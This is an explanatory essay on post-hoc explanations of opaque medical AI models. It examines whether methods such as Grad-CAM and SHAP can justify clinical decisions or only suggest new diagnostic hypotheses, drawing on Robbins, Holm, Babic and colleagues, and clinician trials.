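# Explanations of opaque medical AI as a source of new diagnostic reasons, and as justification for decisions

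## Opaque models, explanations of their outputs, and the question

Medical AI models take in a patient's data, such as a scan, a blood test or monitor readings, and return a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that neither their makers nor the doctors who use them can tell from the model itself why it gave a particular output. Deep neural networks are the standard example. To try to find the reasons, researchers apply a separate method to the trained model, which produces an account of the output called a post-hoc explanation. A doctor may want this explanation to check a diagnosis before acting on it, while a researcher may want it because the model could have picked up a sign of disease that medicine has missed. People disagree about whether the same explanation can serve both purposes.

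### How a diagnostic network learns

A neural network that classifies images takes in each image as a grid of numbers, applies many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for each possible answer. Training sets the multipliers. The developer runs a case with a known answer through the network, and a program measures the error in the scores and adjusts every multiplier slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The process repeats with further cases, many thousands of times.

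In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a network to label breast MRI scans, each showing one breast, as no lesion, benign or malignant. Of their 1,022 scans, they used 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for the final test, where the network chose the right label 57% of the time. They wanted a network to study and did not try hard to make it a good one. The training labels gave the network only the answer for each scan, without describing what a malignant lesion looks like. This is why such a network might find a sign that no radiologist knows, and why nobody has a list of the signs it uses.

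The developer can print out every multiplier, but no line of the printout corresponds to anything like "irregular edge". Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, attribute this to the complexity of the function a deep network computes, which can have hundreds or thousands of input variables and be so irregular that there is no simple rule for whether raising one input makes a given answer more or less likely. A bright spot may count towards cancer in one scan and against it in another, depending on everything around it. Machine learning doesn't always produce such complex functions. Nyrup and Robinson also discuss a machine-learned model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. It is a linear function of nine features, so anyone can see what each contributes.

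Older programs work from rules that a person wrote. For example, a programmer might write a rule to order a chest X-ray if the patient has coughed for three weeks and has lost weight. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), which started much of the argument that follows, the philosopher Scott Robbins uses a chess program to argue that such code makes the reasons for a decision explicit, and that it stays obscure only if its owner chooses to hide it. But the program can't go beyond what its designers thought of, so it may give a terrible answer in a novel case.

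Robbins calls the features of a case that count for or against a decision "considerations". In such a rule, these are the length of the cough and the loss of weight. Hard-coding a consideration means writing it into an explicit rule, score or checklist that people can read. An opaque model also has considerations, in the sense that some features of the scan affected its output and others didn't. But nobody wrote them down, and post-hoc explanations are attempts to recover them.

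### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map colours an image by how much each part contributed to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how strongly the score for one answer, say "malignant", depends on the network's internal activity at each location. In an example from *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization*, a network correctly scored a chest X-ray as tuberculosis, and the heat map lit up most clearly over the right upper lobe of the lung, where the disease was. But the X-ray showed both patchy shadows in that lobe and a thickened lining at the top of the lung. Because the heat map shows only location, the radiologist has to interpret whether the score depended on the shadows, the lining or something else in the same place.

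Feature weights suit data that come as a list of named measurements. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, which was developed from the records of some 53,000 procedures and predicts whether a patient under anaesthetic is about to run short of oxygen. The model adds up a large number of small decision trees, which makes it about as hard to read as a neural network. According to the University of Washington, the anaesthesiologists told the developers, "We want to know why," so the screen shows what contributes to the risk. For one patient the odds were 2.4 times normal, which the explanation broke down into four factors multiplied together: 1.9 for high body-mass index, 1.4 for shallow breaths, 0.75 for a normal pulse (which lowers the risk) and 1.2 for everything else.

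The best-known recipe for such weights is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If f(x) is the model's output for patient x, SHAP finds a baseline φ₀ and one weight φᵢ per feature such that

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each feature's weight is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% with no information about the patient, 20% given only that he is obese, 10% given only that his breathing is shallow, and 40% given both. Obesity raises the risk by 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its weight is 20. Shallow breathing raises it by 0 or 20, so its weight is 10. The starting risk and the two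 weights add up to the model's output, 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. But the weights don't show that shallow breathing by itself makes no difference in this model, which a doctor would want to know.

Calculating a model's output from only some of a patient's features also requires a choice. Most models need a value for every feature, so the analyst has to decide what to put in for the features that are supposed to be absent. The weights are guaranteed to be unique only once that choice is fixed, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice affects the result. Two careful analysts can therefore get different weights for the same model and the same patient.

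LIME, a slightly older method, makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. In the example, sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME and SHAP both list features and show how strongly each counts for or against the prediction, but the reader has to work out why a feature should matter.

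A counterfactual image instead shows what would have to change in the input for the model's output to change. *Position Paper* (2025), a review of explanation methods in medical AI, describes work in which an image-generating network altered chest X-rays slightly until the classifier's answer flipped from "diseased" to "healthy". Someone then has to find and name the difference between the original and altered images, which may be hard if the network has changed several things at once.

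For the last kind of explanation, a researcher looks inside the network for concepts that people already have names for. She collects images that show a concept and images that don't, and looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them. She can then measure how much moving in that direction changes the output. Nyrup and Robinson note that in pathology, this kind of work lets an algorithm identify groups of pixels as glands, whereas a heat map would only highlight a region of the slide. The same method can produce counterfactuals. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) located clinical concepts as directions inside a model that generates chest X-rays, and moved along them to exaggerate or reduce one feature at a time. They call the study preliminary.

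Named concepts seem to leave the least for a person to interpret, and they are probably the most convenient of the four for checking a diagnosis. Their drawback for finding something new is that a search for concepts on a list can't find one that isn't on it. Some methods look for recurring patterns without a list, but a person then has to interpret those patterns.

Nyrup and Robinson split this leftover work into two parts. A person has to translate what the explanation returns into terms she uses for the world, which they call semantic mapping, and she needs enough domain knowledge to see why the feature would bear on the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. If the prediction depends on pixels scattered over several cameras, nobody can say what the feature is. If it depends on the slip road that leads to the junction, both the feature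 and its relevance are clear. If it depends on a car park on the other side of town, people can identify the feature but don't know why it predicts jams, as would be the case with an unknown sign of disease.

### Faithfulness

All this assumes that the explanation is right about the model, and it may not be. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Poolpol and colleagues define it strictly for heat maps: the map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. They test this by removing patches of the image one at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracking the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly, so the area under the curve of confidence against patches removed will be small.

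The result of this faithfulness test depends on how the patches are removed. With the best removal method, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, against 0.512 for patches removed in random order, so it had identified regions the network relied on. When the team painted the patches black instead, the scores were 0.347 and 0.355, and Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance. Black squares are unlike anything in the training scans, and they probably disrupt the network's output wherever they fall.

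Judging whether a heat map looks sensible does not work as a test of it, because a doctor and a network can rely on the same region for different reasons. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues use as an illustration, all the methods aimed at that diagnosis highlighted the lesion, yet their scores over the whole test set differed a good deal. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports strong agreement between experts and heat maps on where to look in 74.7% of cases, but claims only that the maps are plausible.

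Faithfulness also concerns how well an explanation matches the model, not the disease, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that relies on an irrelevant feature. A hospital in Taiwan shows its staff SHAP weights next to an alert for falling blood pressure during dialysis. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), who describe the system in *From principles to practice*, want the screen to make clear that the weights describe the model's behaviour, not causes.

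Most of the methods above explain one output for one patient. Explaining a model in general means finding out what it relies on across patients, and one case is weak evidence of that. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests building up the general picture by explaining several representative cases. It also describes a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the answer. The weights for a single patient would have been enough to expose a model's reliance on the ID number, but someone who hopes to have found a new sign of disease needs much more than one patient.

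### Where the question arose

In 2018 a committee of twelve experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi reviewed six existing sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all. Most fitted under the four principles of medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) argued that AI needs a fifth, which they called explicability. It combines intelligibility, an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, an answer to who is responsible for the way it works. They also recommended a framework under which people could obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions.

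Robbins replied the following year. He grants that explanations have epistemic value, since a doctor might learn from them how to diagnose a disease better. But the principle of explicability has an ethical purpose. It is supposed to prevent harm by enabling a human to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the model's decision. Robbins argues that the human can do this only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable, and someone who knows that could hard-code them and do without the opaque model. If the explanation reveals a consideration nobody had thought of, such as the colour of the patient's eyes in Robbins's example, the doctor may have learned something, but she can't yet tell whether the diagnosis was a good one.

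That leaves two questions, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. Can an explanation of an opaque model reveal a diagnostic reason that is new to medicine? If it can, does the explanation also justify the decision it came with?

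## What an explanation must do to justify a decision

A justifying explanation is one that someone uses to check a single decision against considerations medicine already accepts. A doctor looks at what the model used for this patient, compares it with what she knows to be good reasons for the diagnosis, and then decides whether to follow the output. "Justifying" refers to this purpose, and the check may well count against the decision.

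### Motivating and justifying reasons

People sometimes do the right thing for a bad reason. Philosophers therefore distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that led someone to act, from justifying reasons, the considerations that count in favour of the act. Robbins, who cites Jonathan Dancy's *Practical Reality* for this distinction, gives the example of a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. The move happens to be the best one available. The player's reason doesn't justify it, but something else about the position does, perhaps that the move traps the opponent's queen.

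The reason a player made a move matters even if the move was the best one. If she chose it by the look of the board, nobody should ask her for advice on the next move, because choosing that way won't usually produce good moves. A model that reaches a correct diagnosis by relying on something irrelevant has the same problem. Robbins also imagines an algorithm that flags a man as a dangerous criminal because of his race, when he really is dangerous. The explanation fails to justify the label even though the label is correct.

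A model's "motivating reasons" are the features that affected its output, since a model has no motives. Whether those features are good reasons is a medical question that cannot be answered by analyzing the model.

Robbins rules out some other possible explanations. One is DeepMind's account of how its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, picks a move, which is that it simulates many games and then plays the move that came up most often. This is accurate, but it mentions no feature of the position that a Go player could assess. Another is a good track record. Suppose a nurse asks why the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, and is told only that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it.

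The sponge example somewhat understates how much a track record can justify, because everyone already knows that a sponge shouldn't be there. If the surgeon had made an unusual cut that nobody else in the room understood, her record would be some reason to think the cut was right. A doctor with an accurate but opaque model is often in the same position as the others in that room, so the argument about validation below is harder to settle than the sponge example makes it seem.

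### All and only the considerations that contributed

Robbins wants an explanation to contain "all (and only) the considerations important for their contribution to a particular decision". If an explanation leaves one out, the doctor may approve an output that depended on something she would have rejected. If it includes one that played no part, she may reject a good output because of a bad reason the model never used, or accept a bad output because of a good reason it never used.

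Nobody could meet this standard literally for a deep network, because thousands of pixels each make some tiny difference to the output. The word "important" allows an explanation to list only the features that changed the output substantially, but then someone has to decide how much is substantial. Prescience, which warns anaesthetists about low oxygen, attributed a factor of 1.2 to "everything else", and an anaesthetist can't check a factor without knowing what is in it. She can probably accept that when the factor is 1.2, but she couldn't if it were 3.

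The list also has to be in terms that a doctor can judge. Heat maps are poor at this because they show only location. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls this the interpretability gap and warns that the clinician will very likely fill it by assuming that the model used the same features she finds important. If so, she is evaluating her own reasons instead of the features the model used.

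Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the doctor and not the patient, because the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and has the knowledge to evaluate it. He gives the example of a man whose bank refuses him a loan and cites his debt-to-income ratio. The man can see that the ratio is relevant, but he doesn't know whether his is high enough to justify a refusal. The person who checks an explanation needs to know which features matter, in which direction, and at what level. They also need an agreed standard to check it against. Robbins points out that if an algorithm painted a modern picture and gave a reason for each brushstroke, nobody could use the reasons to reject a stroke, because painters have no agreed list of good reasons for one.

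A person with such a list and the right knowledge can accept or overrule the output. Robbins takes this to be the kind of human control that people have in mind when they demand explanations.

### A sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment matters, so hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In an example with invented figures, an opaque model triggers an alert whenever it estimates the risk at 20% or more. For one patient the estimate is 31%. The starting risk is 4%, and a SHAP explanation divides the other 27 percentage points among three items.

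| Item on the screen | Points | Is it a reason to suspect sepsis? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate of 4.1 mmol/L | +10 | Yes. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a normal level is below about 2. | Passes |
| Mean blood pressure of 62 mmHg | +8 | Yes. Pressure falls in severe infection, and doctors usually worry below 65. | Passes |
| Lactate test ordered at 3.10 a.m. | +9 | No. The hour depends on when staff became worried. | Fails |

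Staff order most routine blood tests for the morning. When someone orders one at ten past three at night, it is often because a nurse or doctor thought the patient looked worse, so the hour may predict sepsis quite well in the hospital's past records. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The hour is a shortcut because it depends on when staff choose to test. If the doctor who reads the alert also ordered the test, nine of the points come from her own suspicion, and she would be counting it twice. If the hospital starts testing everybody's lactate overnight, the hour will no longer help predict sepsis, and the model will produce alerts for patients who are fine.

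The hour can still be useful to some people. A doctor who has just come on shift might well want to know that a colleague was worried at 3 a.m., but she should then ring the colleague and ask what the worry was.

The hour fails because it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Robbins also counts a consideration as inappropriate if it is unethical to use. Suppose the model gave lower scores to patients without insurance, because doctors had tested them less often in the past and so had recorded fewer cases of sepsis among them. Insurance would then help to predict what the records contain, and a doctor should still refuse to let it count against a patient. An acceptable consideration has to be both relevant and ethically permissible. (A feature that medicine has no view on yet can't pass this check either, and accepting a new one takes further evidence.)

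The doctor can't conclude from the failure that the patient doesn't have sepsis, just as the chess player's bad reason didn't show that her move was bad. She also can't defend the alert by subtracting the nine points and noting that the remaining 22% is still above the threshold. A SHAP weight is an average, and subtracting it doesn't give the output the model would have had without that feature. In the earlier example of obesity and shallow breathing, subtracting obesity's 20 points from the 40% leaves 20%, but the model's output without information about obesity was 10%.

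She can set the 31% aside and examine the patient. High lactate and low blood pressure are strong reasons to look for an infection and start treatment, with or without a model. The alert prompted her to see him, but her justification for treating him comes from what doctors already knew about lactate and blood pressure.

She should also report the fault, because it will matter more for other patients. Someone with normal lactate and normal pressure might set off an alert almost entirely because of the hour. Worse, a patient who deteriorates at ten in the morning, when everyone's tests are being done, might get 18% and no alert, and a doctor who checks explanations only when an alert arrives will never see that case.

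If the screen had listed only lactate and blood pressure, the explanation would have passed the check, and the doctor would know that the model had used good reasons. She still wouldn't know whether it had weighed them properly. The true risk for patients like this one might be 12% or 60%. To find out, someone has to compare the model's estimates with what happened to a large number of patients.

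### Ersatz understanding

The check also assumes that the three items on the screen are the ones the model used. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that doctors aren't justified in assuming this. They describe a developer who uses the opaque model to make predictions and fits a second, simpler model to its outputs only to explain them. The simpler model can't match the opaque one perfectly, or the two would be the same, so the reasons it supplies are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for the prediction. A doctor who reads them gets the false impression that she understands the model better, which Babic and colleagues call ersatz understanding.

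They add that the explanations may be unstable. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why.

This could spoil the sepsis check. In the hospital's records, high lactate often coincides with tests done in the small hours. A simple imitation of the model might therefore fit its outputs nearly as well by giving 19 points to lactate and none to the hour. The doctor would then see two good reasons and approve an alert that also depended partly on the hour of the test, which is a bad reason.

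*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reports a stronger version of the objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. But this only proves that an explanation leaves things out. "The alert depended heavily on the hour of the test" may be true and very useful, even though it omits nearly everything about how the model works.

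The description of an explanation as a second model fitted to the first suits LIME better than it suits a heat map like Grad-CAM, which is computed from the network's own internal activity. Neither is guaranteed to be faithful to the model, but researchers can measure how faithful it is. Using their best method of measurement, Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance on breast scans. So the match between explanation and model is not always luck, but a hospital would have to establish it for its own model and explanation method, and a doctor can't do that at the bedside.

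Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. Human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements, and people confidently rely on those explanations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Holm makes a similar reply with the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but helps people understand how gases behave. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do this has some understanding of the model, even if she knows little about how it works internally.

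The comparison with human experts seems weaker to the extent that a doctor can question a colleague. If the colleague says she suspected sepsis because of the lactate level, others can ask what she would have thought if it had been normal, and hold her to that answer next time. A post-hoc explanation places no such constraint on the model's later outputs. A user can change the inputs and rerun the model, which Babic and colleagues recommend as a better way to build trust, but this tests the model and doesn't require the explanation.

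In the most important part of the defence, Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can give a doctor evidence to justify her own decision, even if it cannot justify the model's output. They would have her combine that evidence with information about the system's reliability, training data, known weaknesses and design.

They argue that a good justification for a decision need not be the actual reason for it. Their example is a manager who turns down a proposal to improve his organisation's technology because he fears for his own role. He says there is no money, which is true and is still a good justification for turning the proposal down. They also note the drawback that he would say no even if money turned up, so the reason he gave is no guide to what he will do.

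This reverses the chess example, in which the player admits to a bad reason for a good move. The manager offers a good reason that wasn't his. In the sepsis case, such a reason supports the doctor's decision but not the model's output. If the explanation lists lactate when the model used the hour of the test, lactate is still a good reason to treat this patient. But the next patient tested at 3 a.m. may set off an alert despite having normal lactate. Hatherley and colleagues are right that an unfaithful explanation can help a doctor reach a decision she can defend. However, the objection still applies to using the explanation to approve the model's output, which is the check that Robbins described.

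An explanation that looks faithful and shows nothing wrong may still prove little. *The AI/ML Wars*, a post on the blog Error Statistics, applies the statistical principle that a claim has passed a real test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. If an explanation method had no chance of revealing that a model was biased, a clean explanation is no evidence that the model is unbiased. The post quotes the philosopher David Watson's complaint that explanation methods "do not even bother to quantify expected error rates". Someone could estimate an error rate for the sepsis alert's explanations by deliberately training a model to depend on the hour of the test and counting how often the explanation includes the hour.

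### Validation in place of explanation

Many critics of explanations would drop the check. They think a doctor may rely on a model that does well in thorough validation, as she relies on a drug. Validation means testing how well a model performs on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Holm describes the disagreement as one between two views. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using the output of a black-box model only if she has a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the model has met the standards medicine uses to judge the safety and reliability of drugs and devices.

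On Holm's Explanation View, an explanation is necessary but not sufficient to justify a decision, so its supporters can also want validation. It conflicts with the Validation View over validated models that come without an explanation, which only the Validation View permits a doctor to use.

The case for validation relies heavily on the example of drugs. *The AI/ML Wars* quotes Ghassemi and colleagues, who pointed out in the *Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that scientists still disagree about how paracetamol works, although randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) describes a related argument from 2019 by the philosopher Alex London. He holds that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work, because little is known about the underlying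 causes and they can often intervene before they understand those causes. The paper adds that eating citrus fruit to prevent scurvy probably saved thousands of sailors' lives before anyone knew why it worked.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) also treat reliability as central. According to Pierce and colleagues, they hold that a doctor is not morally justified in giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. A second algorithm meant to make the first transparent doesn't supply this knowledge, because one can ask the same questions about the second. But Durán and Jongsma don't want to give up on explanation entirely, because they think doing so would erode trust in medical AI enough to defeat much of the purpose of using it.

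Holm's main answer is that doctors are supposed to make many decisions together with the patient. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque model ranks the removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate and list the side effects, but can't explain why this operation is more likely to have a good result than the alternatives. Without that explanation, they can hardly weigh the options together. Holm limits his claim to shared decisions like this one, and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough in other cases.

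The example shows that something is missing, but a post-hoc explanation might not provide it. Suppose a SHAP screen attributed the ranking to the size of the tumour and a gene variant. The patient would learn what the model had used, but she would still want to know how much the operation reduces the risk for women with that variant. That answer has to come from clinical studies, which the doctor can cite directly if they exist. Holm may be right that the patient deserves reasons, but it does not follow that an explanation of the model is the way to give them to her.

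The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. Pierce and colleagues quote critics who observe that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as new data come in. Even an algorithm that never changes can become unreliable when the hospital around it changes, as in the case of the overnight lactate tests.

A doctor also needs to know exactly what a model was validated to predict. Pierce and colleagues discuss acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, for which a review of prediction models found 44 different definitions. For most of the models, developers claimed to use the same international definition but interpreted it differently, and most interpretations left out urine output, the part that best predicts how the patient will do. A model could therefore predict "acute kidney injury" very accurately and a doctor still wouldn't know what it had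 predicted or what to do about it. The developer would have to publish the definition to fix this, since no heat map or list of weights would.

The Validation View helps only where a device has been validated. Babic and colleagues, who want well-designed trials for the riskier devices, noted in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI-based medical devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market and usually involves no clinical trial.

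The two sides are closer than the names suggest once they discuss particular decisions. Babic and colleagues are content with a black box that detects irregular heart rhythms, if it is more accurate than a readable model. For a model that decides which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they want reasons that everyone can see in advance. They would get these from a model simple enough to read, and accept some loss of accuracy if necessary, because a post-hoc explanation isn't good enough for a decision about fairness. Robbins also thinks that some outputs need no explanation. If an algorithm classifies a mole as malignant, the consequence is a biopsy, and dermatologists themselves find it hard to put into words what a malignant mole looks like. He says the same of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which recognised 93% of cases where human operators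 recognised 73%. It can only add a warning. (He admits in a note that operators might come to rely on it and stop listening for themselves.)

Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is usually enough to justify a decision about the current patient, and that the value of a scientific explanation lies in better care for future patients. This seems right for many diagnoses, where a doctor can act on a well-tested output and confirm it later. It is less convincing when the patient is unlike those in the tests, because the accuracy figure is an average over people who may have little in common with him. An explanation could in principle show that the model was relying on something odd in his case, but experiments are needed to find out whether doctors would notice.

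### Trials with clinicians

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in *JAMA* that tested almost exactly this. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Each of the 457 clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations alongside the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone.

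On their own, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Predictions from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia, and the clinicians presumably knew that, but on average they still followed the model when it was wrong.

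Two features of the study partly excuse the clinicians. The explanations were images, so a clinician had to work out that a highlighted patch of bone meant that bone density had affected the output. A written reason such as "Test ordered at 3.10 a.m." is much easier to spot. The clinicians were also reading descriptions in a survey, with no patient to examine. But hospitals do use heat maps, and doctors on a ward have less time than survey respondents, so the result still counts against the idea that explanations will protect patients from model outputs based on bad reasons.

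*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent study, compared several kinds of explanation in experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia published it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The lay people judged whether pictures of moles showed cancer, and the physicians listed the likely diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map, or a plain-language explanation written by a large language model.

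According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to a model that was usually right. The written explanations persuaded them most, and raised their confidence even when the model was wrong. The lay people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones, but an explanation that justifies a decision needs specific reasons, because readers cannot check vague ones.

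The primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better, and did best when they saw the prediction with no explanation. This is surprising if you expect medical knowledge to make explanations useful. The result leaves open how dermatologists would have done, but primary care physicians are the sort of doctor who might use such a tool.

Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays with heat maps than with only the black-box output. Those with heat maps more often followed the model when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, which is what a check should achieve. The task may have helped, because a lesion is in a particular place. A radiologist who sees the heat map over healthy lung can tell that something is wrong without having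 to guess which feature mattered there. In the Michigan trial, the question was which of three diseases had caused the patient's breathing to fail, and the location of a patch is much less help in answering that.

Some studies measure confidence and trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that both rose significantly when dermatologists had explanations as well as the AI's classifications. This has some value, because doctors are more likely to use a good system if they trust it. But higher trust and confidence aren't evidence that doctors can tell good reasons from bad ones, and the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study were also more confident when the model was wrong.

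The timing of the AI's diagnosis and explanation appears to matter. HospiMedica reports that participants relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation before forming their own view, and that the findings favour screens that make users commit to a first diagnosis before they see the model's. Hatherley and colleagues recommend the same, or a forced wait of 30 seconds before the output appears. A doctor who has already written down why she suspects sepsis can compare her reasons with the list on the screen.

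Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the dermatology study, has argued that explanations are better used for auditing. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave, reports her view that advice which seems transparent can make people overconfident, and that explanations should be used to monitor systems and catch their flaws. An auditor of the sepsis model could sort a thousand patients, including those who never set off an alert, by how many points the hour of the test had contributed. The auditor would easily see a pattern that a doctor with one patient and a few minutes might overlook.

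## How an explanation that suggests a hypothesis differs from one that justifies

An auditor who searches a thousand explanations for bad reasons may also find a reason she can't classify as good or bad. The hour of a blood test was easy to classify, because everyone knows it has nothing to do with whether the patient has sepsis. For some other features, nobody knows whether they are related to the disease. An explanation that lists such a feature doesn't help check the diagnosis, but it may give researchers a hypothesis to test.

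### The patient's eye colour

Robbins imagines a model that uses a very specific eye colour as a consideration in diagnosing a disease, though he names neither the colour nor the disease. A doctor who reads this in an explanation has no grounds to accept or reject eye colour as a reason for the diagnosis. Medicine has never connected it with the disease, but eye colour depends on genes and pigment, so it could well be connected with some disease, whereas a patient's ID number could not plausibly be.

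The next step is to treat the connection as a hypothesis and test whether that eye colour correlates with the disease. If it does, and the correlation is strong enough to matter medically, the explanation has given medicine a consideration nobody had thought of. Doctors can then check eye colour when diagnosing the disease, and programmers can hard-code it into conventional software.

An explanation is discovery-oriented when someone uses it to suggest a new consideration that researchers then have to test. Robbins states that such an explanation doesn't justify, because nobody can use it to defend a specific decision. The doctor doesn't know whether eye colour is a good reason until researchers have tested it. If the test succeeds and the explanation for a later patient lists eye colour, she can check it just as she checks lactate. But her knowledge that eye colour is a good reason comes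 from the test, and the explanation only gave somebody the idea of running it.

People often want explanations for purposes other than deciding whether to approve of something. Robbins gives the example of an accurate weather-forecasting program. Nobody thinks it wrong to use its forecasts without knowing how it produces them, but a meteorologist might learn something about the weather by finding out. He also mentions his daughter, who sometimes starts dancing and can't say why. She doesn't owe him an explanation, but if she told him she loved dancing, he might sign her up for a class.

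### One text, two uses

Whether an explanation justifies a decision or suggests a hypothesis depends on what medicine knows at the time, not on the explanation's wording. In Wilson's disease, which is inherited, copper builds up in the liver and the brain, and many patients have a brownish ring around the edge of the cornea where some of the copper has collected. If a model diagnoses the disease from a photograph and a list of symptoms, and its explanation includes the line "ring at edge of cornea, +15 points", a doctor today recognises the ring as a good reason for the diagnosis. But doctors first described the ring only in the early twentieth century. In 1890 the same line would have meant as little to a doctor as the eye colour does in Robbins's example, though it would have given a researcher an excellent hypothesis.

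A single explanation can both justify a decision and suggest a hypothesis. If it lists high lactate and a particular eye colour, the doctor can check the lactate and a researcher can investigate the eye colour.

| | Justifying explanation | Discovery-oriented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the model use good reasons for this patient? | Is this feature a sign of the disease in general? |
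| Who uses it | The doctor responsible for the patient | A researcher |
| When | Before the doctor acts on the output | At any time, usually across many past cases |
| Standard of success | The doctor accepts good outputs and overrules bad ones | The feature holds up in patients the model never saw |
| Need for faithfulness | High, since the doctor is judging what the model used | Lower, since a separate test will judge the feature |
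| What follows | A decision about one patient | A study, and perhaps a new diagnostic sign |

Justifying a decision and suggesting a hypothesis call for different explanation designs. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that an explanation for clinicians identify the evidence behind the output, its uncertainty and its bearing on the immediate decision. It considers an explanation useful in the clinic only when it helps people decide whether to accept, question or disregard a recommendation. A developer who followed this advice would probably favour features that clinicians already have names for, and might group the rest under an item like Prescience's "everything else". That would make the display better for an anaesthetist, but a researcher looking for new hypotheses would want to see the features grouped under that item.

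Doctors usually have less time to interpret an explanation that justifies a decision than researchers have for one that suggests a hypothesis. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, cites an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning had to classify cases. SHAP explanations confused them and didn't improve their performance. This is a serious problem for a doctor with a few minutes to spend on an alert. It is less serious for a research team, which can spend months on one puzzling feature, rerun the model with altered inputs and ask specialists what the feature might be.

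### Discovery and justification in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, terms philosophers still use. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and they would be just as sure of it if Kekulé had made the story up.

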